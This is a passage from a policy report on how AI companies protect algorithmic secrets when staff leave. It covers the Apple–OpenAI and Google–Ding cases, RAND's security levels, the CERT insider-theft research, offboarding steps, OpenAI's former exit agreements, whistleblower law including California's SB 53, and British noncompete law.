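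The two sides then agreed on terms that would make such an order unnecessary. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The promise is not an admission, and it restricts OpenAI little if the company has none of Apple's secrets. The copies probably matter more, because Apple's experts may be able to use them to establish which files the engineers opened.

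OpenAI has also asked Davila to dismiss the case, and he took that request under consideration in October. Later that month he ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). He set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*, 2026), almost 18 months after Liu left Apple.

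### Which controls would have mattered

| | Ding at Google | Liu at Apple (alleged) | Returning employee at OpenAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the files left | Mostly 8 to 19 months before he resigned | From about 18 days after he left | Some on his last day |
| Available signals | Side company, investor pitches, badge use while abroad, a late upload | Missing laptop, no reply to exit requests, activity by a former employee | Transfers to personal accounts |
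| Who noticed | Google, after learning of his pitch in Beijing | Apple, in its own investigation | OpenAI, in forensic work for the lawsuit |
| Delay from first copying | About 19 months | Not public | About 4 months |

Some employers review the last 30 or 90 days of a departing employee's activity. When Ding resigned, a 90-day review would have covered his upload in early December but missed the 2,000 pages, the last of which he had taken about eight months before he resigned. For people with access to the most valuable information, it makes more sense to review their activity as far back as the company's logs go. The company could do this when they resign and also when it catches them in a smaller breach, as Google caught Ding.

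A rule that staff must disclose outside businesses would have helped less directly. Ding would presumably have lied, as he did in his signed statement, but the lie would have given Google clear grounds to act as soon as it heard about Zhisuan, without having to prove theft first. Google could also have looked for his name in company registers and publicity for investor events. Such checks intrude on people's private lives, and most side projects are harmless, so an AI company would do better to limit them to the few people who can access its most sensitive systems. It also needs to make honest disclosure safe, because engineers who expect to lose their jobs for mentioning side projects will stop mentioning them.

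In Liu's case, the useful controls were shutting off a former employee's login, testing that it is off and recovering the laptop. These are cheaper and raise few objections because they don't stop the person from working for a competitor. A noncompete would have kept Liu away from OpenAI's hardware team, but he could still have opened Apple's storage from home.

Apple could also have planned the handover better. After Liu's last day had begun, a colleague was moving years of work on a 64-gigabyte drive that was too small for it, and six weeks later the colleague was still asking him questions. If Liu's team had collected his files and notes before he left, it would have had less reason to contact him at OpenAI. Apple could then have told staff to send any remaining questions through a manager, which would have made an unexplained message or login stand out much sooner.

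## RAND's security levels and what offboarding involves

Google and Apple could have prevented much of their trouble with better control of files and logins. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined for RAND the harder problem of what an AI company would have to do to protect its algorithmic insights, including those its staff carry in their heads. Once a company decides which insights matter and which adversaries it fears, their framework lists the measures it would probably need.

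### How the experts rated former employees

The study lists 44 attack vectors, or ways an adversary could obtain an insight, 38 of which come from RAND's 2024 report about model weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in friendly conversation, and getting information from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify former employees under human intelligence, alongside bribery, extortion and seduction. That category fits a spy working on a reluctant source better than it fits an ordinary job change, because a researcher who joins a competitor needs no persuading to use what they know.

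The one example they give for this vector, the federal indictment of Linwei Ding, is about copied files and not remembered knowledge.

Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged each vector for five classes of attacker. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee. RAND attributes this to human and process failures at the company, which mean that the attacker needs little skill.

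These ratings have several weaknesses besides the small number of experts. The participants gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined into scores from one to five, so a high score mainly reflects how many experts thought an attack was possible. The report doesn't include the full scores, and the appendix it cites for them is about compartmentalisation. Three participants were specialists in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The workshop took place a month before Meta began its hiring campaign, so the experts had not yet seen how fast senior researchers could move when a rival offered enough money.

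### The five levels

Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker and includes everything in the levels before it. The measures most relevant to departing staff fall into three groups, depending on what they protect.

| Level | Files | Access | Remembered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring software on laptops and servers | Strong logins for internal test models | NDAs that name algorithmic insights |
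| 2 | Encrypted devices that the company can wipe remotely | Permissions by role, removed promptly at exit | Need-to-know sharing, exit reminders |
| 3 | No USB drives, software that blocks suspicious transfers | Temporary administrator rights, alerts on unusual behaviour | Formal compartments, each with its own NDA |
| 4 | Individually marked copies, searches at the door of secure rooms | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material | Travel approval, review of publications |
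| 5 | Supervised hand delivery between compartments | Cleared staff only, no remote work | One top compartment per person |

The level 1 NDA must explicitly cover insights. This is an easy improvement on a general promise to protect "confidential information", because it makes clear to researchers that a training recipe counts even if they never save a copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present NDAs as a complement to technical controls.

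Level 2 contains the framework's main measure for people who are leaving. The employer promptly revokes all access, recovers devices, confirms that the person has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing duties. The confirmation is the weak part, since Xuechen Li and Ding both signed assurances of this kind that were allegedly or provably false.

At level 3 the company begins using software that learns each person's normal pattern of work on its systems and raises an alert when it changes, such as when someone opens an unfamiliar set of documents or downloads far more than usual. This monitoring would probably miss a researcher who rereads their own team's results before an interview elsewhere. The temporary administrator rights are more dependable than the monitoring because they expire automatically, even if whoever handles the departure forgets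 to revoke them.

The order of the levels fits poorly with the experts' ratings. The experts thought an amateur could exploit a former employee, and level 1 should stop most amateurs. But at level 1 an employee can still read almost everything, and only an NDA discourages them from repeating it after they leave. The measures that limit what a departing employee knows start informally at level 2 and become enforceable at level 3.

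At level 4, "exit screening" means that guards check people for drives, printouts and photographs whenever they leave a secure room, not when they resign. Staff also need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They must also take holidays, partly so that whoever covers for them might notice something wrong. Most of these rules apply to current employees, and the employer can no longer enforce them once the job ends.

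One level 4 measure could in principle catch someone using a remembered secret. The company circulates slightly different versions of a sensitive document, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, and watches for one of them to turn up elsewhere. This works well for leaked documents, but it would catch a remembered secret only if the former employee remembered the altered setting and the old employer somehow saw the rival's recipe. It also requires giving some employees a slightly wrong recipe.

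Level 5 is for companies that expect a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. Only people with a government clearance or the equivalent can access certain insights, and the company may exclude foreign nationals. Some staff might have to live on site. Such rules would shut out many current AI researchers. Clearance also doesn't stop anyone from resigning, and its lifelong duty of secrecy covers classified information, which normally doesn't include a company's training recipe.

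None of RAND's five security levels includes garden leave, a noncompete or any other limit on where a person works next. Level 5 includes cooling-off periods, but only for staff who move between compartments inside the company. A researcher could leave a level 5 laboratory and immediately join a domestic competitor, taking what they remember from their own compartment.

### Compartmentalisation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting insights. They illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, on a different team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

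If Dr Chen needs part of the training team's recipe and there are no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1 the company logs the exchange, but Dr Chen can still open the training team's files and read everything. At level 2 she asks her manager, and the training team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3 both teams have codenames, someone cleared for the recipe prepares a sanitised summary, and software records the transfer. By level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer reviews the summary before two people deliver it by hand.

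If Dr Chen resigned the following week, she would take the full recipe with her at level 1 but only a general finding at level 2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the cheapest step, the move from level 1 to level 2. The later levels mainly make it harder to bypass the access limits deliberately. None of them changes what the training team knows, and a rival that wants the recipe would presumably try to hire from that team.

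Compartmentalisation hinders the company's own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes a ban on working in more than one compartment particularly difficult. A team that can't see what its neighbours tried may also repeat their failed experiments, the same duplication the company hoped to force on its competitors. Staff also have less chance to notice safety problems in other teams' work.

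RAND expects the first two security levels to impose little burden, the third to be noticeable, and the last two to change how a company operates, but the study did not measure how much they would slow research. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was burdensome but necessary against strong adversaries. They disagreed about whether it was worthwhile for a given company. Only one of the twenty participants was an AI researcher, so the study had little input from the people who would have to work under these rules.

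A coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase has wider permissions than almost any employee, and its suggestions may reveal one team's methods to another. Limiting what Dr Chen can open achieves little if she can ask the assistant instead, so the assistant needs the same permissions as the person using it.

For most AI companies, need-to-know sharing seems worth the trouble, and formal compartments make sense for a few things, such as the complete recipe for the next major model. A compartment is hard to justify for a trick that competitors will probably find within weeks.

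### What AI companies disclose about their own practice

Companies publish little about how they keep insights from spreading internally. The best-known account is a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", which limits how many employees can learn about sensitive algorithms and new products. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been admitted to it. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, used fingerprint scans at certain doors, and blocked outside connections unless someone approved them.

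These measures fall at different RAND levels. Limiting a project to approved colleagues is somewhere between levels 2 and 3, while isolated computers and fingerprint scans belong to level 4. A newspaper report is therefore not enough to place a company on the scale, and the article gave no evidence of how well the rules worked.

Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in May 2025, when it adopted stricter protection for a new model. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that copying them at that speed would take a long time, which would give the company more chance to notice a theft. The limit would not stop someone from taking a training recipe short enough to fit in an email.

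Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers might already have the measures in levels 1 and 2, but did not check. Outsiders have learned more about exit procedures from lawsuits than from what the companies publish. Details that emerged in lawsuits include xAI's signed certificate and Apple's attempts to arrange an interview with Chang Liu.

### When departing employees take files

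The best-known research on the timing of theft comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has collected insider cases since 2001. *Insider Threat Control* (Hanley and Montelibano, October 2011) drew on 86 cases of intellectual property theft and reported that many of the thieves had taken at least some material within 30 days before leaving. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, March 2013) examined 48 cases and found that more than half of the insiders stole something within 30 days of their departure.

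Moore and colleagues then asked how far back an employer should look. Of the 93 thefts in CERT's database at the time, only 26 had suitable, exact dates for both the last known theft and the departure. They fitted a curve to the 26 gaps between those dates. Under this curve, the share of final thefts that fall within the last *d* days of employment is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.0205)^*d*

which means that, counting back from the last day, each day has about a 2% chance of being the day of the final theft if no later day was. For 60 days the answer is about 70%, the figure CERT is best known for. The same formula gives a little under half for 30 days and about 85% for 90 days. Beyond about 130 days, each extra week of review finds very little.

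The 70% is therefore an estimate from a model, and a statistical test showed that the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly. All the cases came from US courts, so they leave out thieves who were never caught or prosecuted. Employers may also be more likely to find a theft that happened just before someone left, because that is the period they check. The researchers counted only thefts before departure, which would exclude downloads like those Apple accuses Liu of making. The figure also excludes remembered knowledge, because CERT defined theft as copying or removing information.

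CERT also measured the *last* theft, so its finding is useful even for a case like Ding's, in which most of the copying happened much earlier. Employers can start with a 60-day check that triggers a longer one. They should count from the expected last day, as Moore and colleagues did. A person who gives two weeks' notice may have done the copying well before giving it.

According to InformIT, CERT found that very few insiders who took information were selling it, although its staff had expected most to be. Most wanted it for a new job, for a competing business of their own, or for a foreign government or organisation. Scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople were especially likely to take information, so the risk extends beyond the system administrators who can open everything.

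### An offboarding timeline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies follow. When someone's employment ends, control PS-4 requires the organisation to disable their access within a period it sets, cancel their credentials, hold an exit interview, recover its property and keep control of the information they managed. An optional addition has leavers sign an acknowledgement of their continuing legal duties. When someone changes roles, control PS-5 requires the organisation to check whether they still need their old permissions.

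The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) is more detailed and draws on more than 3,000 incidents. Its guidance, RAND's measures and the lessons of the recent lawsuits together give a sequence of steps that begins long before anyone resigns.

| When | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| Throughout employment | Obtains consent to monitoring, lists each person's accounts and devices, removes old permissions when roles change |
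| First sign that someone may leave | Checks that those lists are complete |
| Day of notice | Alerts the IT team and the owners of sensitive data, reviews the past 60 to 90 days, cuts access to what the handover needs |
| Notice period | Collects files and notes, keeps reviewing transfers, agrees in writing what is secret |
| Last day | Closes accounts, changes shared passwords, recovers devices, holds the exit interview |
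| Following 30 days | Tests that old logins fail, looks for attempts to use them, tells colleagues what they may no longer share |
| Up to a year | Repeats the login test, answers the leaver's questions, deletes monitoring records it no longer needs |

The first sign that someone may leave is the hardest stage to handle well. Thinking Machines Lab apparently had two days' warning that its chief technology officer might go, and many employers get none. A company that hears a rumour that someone is interviewing elsewhere has good reason to make sure it knows which laptops and accounts they have. But the rumour doesn't justify cutting them off from their work, since they may stay, and colleagues will learn to hide their plans better. Reducing permissions every time someone changes role is fairer and doesn't depend on guessing who will leave.

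On the day of notice, the manager has to decide whether the employee should keep working. Moore and colleagues assume that the employee will, and designed their review to make this safer. If the employee is on a sensitive project, the manager can stop inviting them to meetings about future plans. Few other steps at this stage affect what the employee will remember, and this one only stops them from learning more.

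A single review during the notice period is not enough. Gardner and colleagues describe a research scientist at a chemical manufacturer who had announced his resignation. His employer examined his laptop, as it routinely did, and gave it back. The next day he copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive. The employer needed to either keep the laptop after examining it or check it again after his last use.

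The exit interview is the employer's last good opportunity to address what a departing employee remembers. Gardner and colleagues recommend reaffirming any nondisclosure agreement. With an AI researcher, it would also help to discuss particular methods, so that the person knows which are secret and can say if they disagree. The employer should be careful about putting the details in a document the person takes home, because that would give them a written record of what they otherwise only remember. The document can name the projects, and the employer can keep the full list.

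CERT advises reviewing another 30 days of activity after an employee's last day. Two of its cases show why the employer should also check again later. One company dismissed its director of information technology but left his administrator account open, and about a month later he used it to delete roughly 1,000 files. At another, a systems administrator resigned after managers ignored a security flaw he had reported. Six months later he used his old email account, which still worked, to tell 5,600 customers about the flaw. The messages crashed the company's servers, and it went out of business soon afterwards.

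Published guidance offers little more for the rest of the year. An employer could name a contact to tell former staff whether a method is still confidential, which would help people who want to follow the rules but aren't sure what they are. A year is a reasonable time to provide this for general efficiency methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls by almost two-thirds in a year, so an old efficiency method gives a competitor less of an advantage. This is an average for the field, though, and an individual secret may stay useful much longer.

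### Monitoring and trust

Hanley and Montelibano give an example of a review of departing staff that searches the company's email records for anyone whose account is about to close, and raises an alert if that person sent more than 50,000 bytes to outside addresses. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. About 8,000 words of plain text fit in 50,000 bytes, so the alert would miss a training recipe of a few hundred words. It would also flag someone who was only sending family photographs.

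They advise against applying such rules to the whole workforce because that would produce too many false alarms. Even among departing employees, most alerts will concern innocent people. If 200 people leave in a year and two of them take files, a review that catches 70% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would produce one or two real cases and about ten false ones. Gardner and colleagues recommend that investigators look for evidence of innocence as well as of wrongdoing.

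The damage can spread beyond the people under investigation. In a survey that Gardner and colleagues describe, insider-risk specialists worried that monitoring and restrictions could infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good people away. Driving people away would be especially counterproductive at an AI company, where a researcher who feels distrusted can often find another job within days and would take the same knowledge with them.

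CERT suggests that treating people well also lowers the risk. Its survey of organisations in an information-sharing group found less insider misbehaviour where staff felt better supported. Only 23 organisations responded, and the causation could run the other way, because a company that has suffered several thefts may become less generous to its staff. Still, fair treatment has other benefits, and Gardner and colleagues think creative workplaces whose staff are in demand elsewhere may need to rely on it more than on surveillance.

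The kind of monitoring matters as much as the amount. A 60- to 90-day review of work systems, mentioned in the contract, applies to everyone who leaves a sensitive team, so it doesn't single anyone out. RAND's level 4 programme would combine data on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications, even for staff who have no plans to leave. A company facing a hostile intelligence service might need that, but at a company that mainly fears losing researchers to a competitor, such monitoring could easily cause more departures than it prevents.

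## OpenAI's exit agreements and the freedom to speak after leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements reminded departing employees to keep secrets and required them to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

### The terms

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which employees earn over several years. They normally think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. OpenAI's separation letter gave people 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested equity. According to a passage from the news site Vox, reproduced in Willison (2024), the accompanying agreement banned criticism of the company for life and made it a breach even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, so people who had accepted the terms could not warn the next person about them.

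Vox later obtained the documents. In two cases they expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the organised sales in which a private company's staff can exchange their shares for cash. He could keep his equity but might never be able to sell it.

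A court might well have refused to enforce these agreements. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and departing employees received only equity they had already earned in return for their silence. OpenAI could have argued that its company documents allowed it to cancel that equity, so letting employees keep it was a benefit. Few employees would have wanted to test that argument in court when they could lose most of their savings.

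### How they became public

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, resigned in April 2024 and declined to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

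Kokotajlo added that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. His refusal to sign the exit agreement therefore did very little to weaken OpenAI's protection for its secrets. The agreement would mainly have added a release from legal claims and his silence about everything that wasn't secret.

Vox published its first report on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that contained the threat. It also published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to cancel equity.

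Executives sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and he made the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

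### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most of the people bound by one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mutual clauses are more likely in exits negotiated by lawyers, so the people still bound may include some of the best-informed former employees.

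AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The low count is weak evidence of how many people OpenAI released, because nobody had to announce their release.

Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people raising safety concerns.

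That month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The SEC has not announced any action. An agreement can discourage staff from talking to regulators without mentioning them. If it forbids all criticism and lists no exceptions, a person whose savings depend on complying has to guess whether calling an official would break it.

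### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help much, because it protects reports of illegal acts and most of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

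They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to use vested equity to punish such criticism. They also wanted current and former staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They asked companies to let staff raise these concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected.

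The signatories' most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that people should first try an adequate anonymous process, if one exists, and should not reveal more than necessary. But under this proposal, the person who wants to publish would often be the one deciding that the process has failed.

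William Saunders, who signed the open letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He treats trade secrets as information about internal systems that would help another organisation copy them. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety work that gives no competitive advantage. A company could allow some of it to be published without helping a rival. The distinction is useful but not always clear, since competitors may also learn from a worrying test result that a new capability is within reach.

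OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google did not comment.

### Secrecy, criticism and reporting

Exit agreements often combine promises that have different purposes. Suppose a departing researcher believes the company released a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires.

| Promise | What it would stop the researcher doing | Legal position in California |
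|---|---|---|
| To keep secrets | Giving a new employer the model's training recipe | Generally enforceable, with exceptions for some confidential reports |
| Not to criticise | Telling an interviewer that the company is careless | No general ban, so it depends on the wording and circumstances |
| Not to report hazards | Telling the state Attorney General about the missing test | Generally unenforceable if the researcher reasonably suspects a violation |

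The Defend Trade Secrets Act provides the exception for secrets. A person is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court filings under seal. It applies to any individual, including former employees. Employers must mention it in contracts that deal with confidential information. An employer that omits it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who never received the notice.

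The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. It also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get evidence, so a former employee who used an old login to collect documents could still be held liable. Finally, it requires a suspected violation of law, and until recently a company that ignored its own safety promises might not have broken any law.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap by making some safety promises binding. Developers above a threshold of computing power must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Under California's general whistleblower law, any employee can report a suspected breach of these duties to the government. The missing test would therefore count as a suspected violation, and the federal immunity should cover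 any trade secret the researcher had to reveal in confidence to explain it.

The law also covers dangers that break no rule, but for fewer people. It forbids any contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company (FindLaw, 2026). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this might mean a large part of the workforce or only a small safety team. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The law does not cover contractors, and it does not expressly protect going public, even when the danger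 is imminent.

This section of the law doesn't mention former employees. A promise not to report, if signed on someone's last day, looks like a contract the law forbids, because they are still an employee. It is less clear how the law applies if the company waits a year and then excludes them from a share sale.

The rules of proof favour workers, which matters because motives are hard to establish. Someone who shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual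 discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so she would need to point to a suspected breach of some law.

California can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating against an employee, about 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more.

### Proposals in Congress

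The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley introduced that May with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee. According to AIWI, the bill would make restrictive NDAs unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith, let them sue in federal court instead of going to arbitration, and give them double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill and that Grassley argues severance agreements and NDAs deter former employees as well as current ones from whistleblowing.

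In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with a 56-44 majority in the Senate. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change in control need not end its chances.

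*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three broader bills would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would remain. A regulator with technical staff could also be a better place for employees to take warnings. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when something is dangerous but legal.

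### Leak or warning

Security teams consider it a leak when a former employee describes unpublished work to a reporter, whatever the motive, and they have good reasons. A log of copied files doesn't show whether the person meant to warn the public or impress a new employer. Even an accurate warning can do harm, for instance by explaining how to get around a model's safeguards. Former employees can also be mistaken or resentful, and many of them work for a competitor.

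Officials and the public often depend on insiders to learn that something is wrong. Current employees risk their jobs by speaking, while former employees have less to lose unless an exit agreement puts their savings at risk. A resignation can also influence lawmakers. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that unnamed sources told Semafor an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill under negotiation in September 2026.

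Sometimes the dispute is about whether a leak happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he gave the board a memo raising concerns about the company's security, and that OpenAI reprimanded him for it. He says the company later dismissed him for leaking a document that, by his account, contained nothing confidential. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which is a reason to have someone independent review such cases.

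### Terms that serve both aims

A company can protect its secrets without a non-disparagement clause, as Kokotajlo's case shows. If a company still wants one, perhaps to settle a bitter dispute, it can pay for the clause separately, limit how long it lasts and make an exception for safety concerns. Vested equity should not depend on signing it. The departing employee also needs enough time to consult a lawyer and permission to show the terms to anyone.

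The secrecy clause can still strictly limit what departing employees tell a new employer, as long as a plain statement of their right to report to officials appears next to it. The company can also keep its ban on taking files, because a researcher who reports a missing test can usually tell an official which records exist and let the official request them. This works less well if the official has no power to demand the records or the company might destroy them.

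According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave only Anthropic full marks in its January 2026 ratings for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement terms can't block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. These scores measure what companies promise in public, not how they treat people. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says the published policy covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies the company had not released.

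The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI says this right takes precedence over its ban on revealing trade secrets, which also binds former employees. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive from any leading developer, but doubts that employees could enforce its promises beyond what the law already requires.

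In the European Union, where the law requires more, the policy also covers former employees. It states that they may be legally protected if they publicly disclose a breach of EU law because they reported it and nobody acted in time, because the danger is imminent, or because they reasonably fear retaliation or the loss of evidence. These protections are close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted. Outside the EU appendix, the policy doesn't mention former employees, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

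## Restrictions on leavers in Britain and East Asia

OpenAI's exit agreements limited what former employees could say, but not where they could work. British law lets an employer keep a researcher away from competitors for months. Governments in East Asia restrict some technical staff directly, through travel controls and criminal law.

### Google DeepMind's noncompetes

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it can ask staff there to sign noncompetes that would be void for their colleagues in California. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that some of DeepMind's AI staff in Britain had noncompetes, often for six months and for a year in some senior cases. Some of them were paid during that period. Google replied that it used noncompetes selectively, to protect its legitimate interests. The number of staff who have them is not public.

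The researchers' main complaint about the paid year off was the lost time. One former employee told Business Insider that few companies would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director, had moved to Microsoft, a competitor that wanted to hire DeepMind staff. He wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over their notice periods and noncompetes, and he urged people not to sign such contracts.

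British start-ups have also objected to restrictions on leavers. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI company founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*, reports that finance and large technology companies often require up to 18 months' notice. He also quotes a letter to the prime minister in which companies including Synthesia and ElevenLabs called the issue "a classic collective action problem". Gilson makes a similar argument about Silicon Valley.

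Noncompetes have not kept DeepMind staff from joining rivals. Across all its offices, including those where noncompetes are void, most recent technical leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The British contracts have at most delayed some of these moves.

### When English courts enforce such terms

English law, like California's, treats noncompetes as unenforceable by default, but it lets the employer justify one. According to Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform*, the clause must protect a legitimate business interest and be reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area. Trade secrets count as such an interest, but a wish to avoid competition does not. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) adds that courts are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.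 DeepMind's longest reported terms are therefore at the limit of what a court would normally allow.

DeepMind would have a fairly strong case for a six-month clause if the researcher had helped choose the training data for the next Gemini model, but a weak one if it had published most of the researcher's work. In either case, a clause that barred the researcher from all work on AI would probably be too broad.

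English judges can also enforce the valid part of a defective clause, which California judges refuse to do. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court found that a six-month noncompete for a consultant at an executive recruitment firm was too broad because it would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in a competitor. The court deleted the words "or interested" and enforced the rest.

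Employers can't always impose garden leave. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to let a bookmaker keep a spread-betting dealer at home during his notice period, because his contract didn't give the bookmaker that right and he needed regular practice to keep his skills. An AI researcher could make the same argument about skills, although employment contracts now usually give the employer the right to impose garden leave.

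Many disputes never reach a judge. Because the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, the Department for Business and Trade worries that workers obey even clauses a court would reject. It estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months. A researcher joining a large AI company can expect the new employer to pay for a lawyer, but one who wants to found a company may have nobody to cover that bill.

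### Where reform stands

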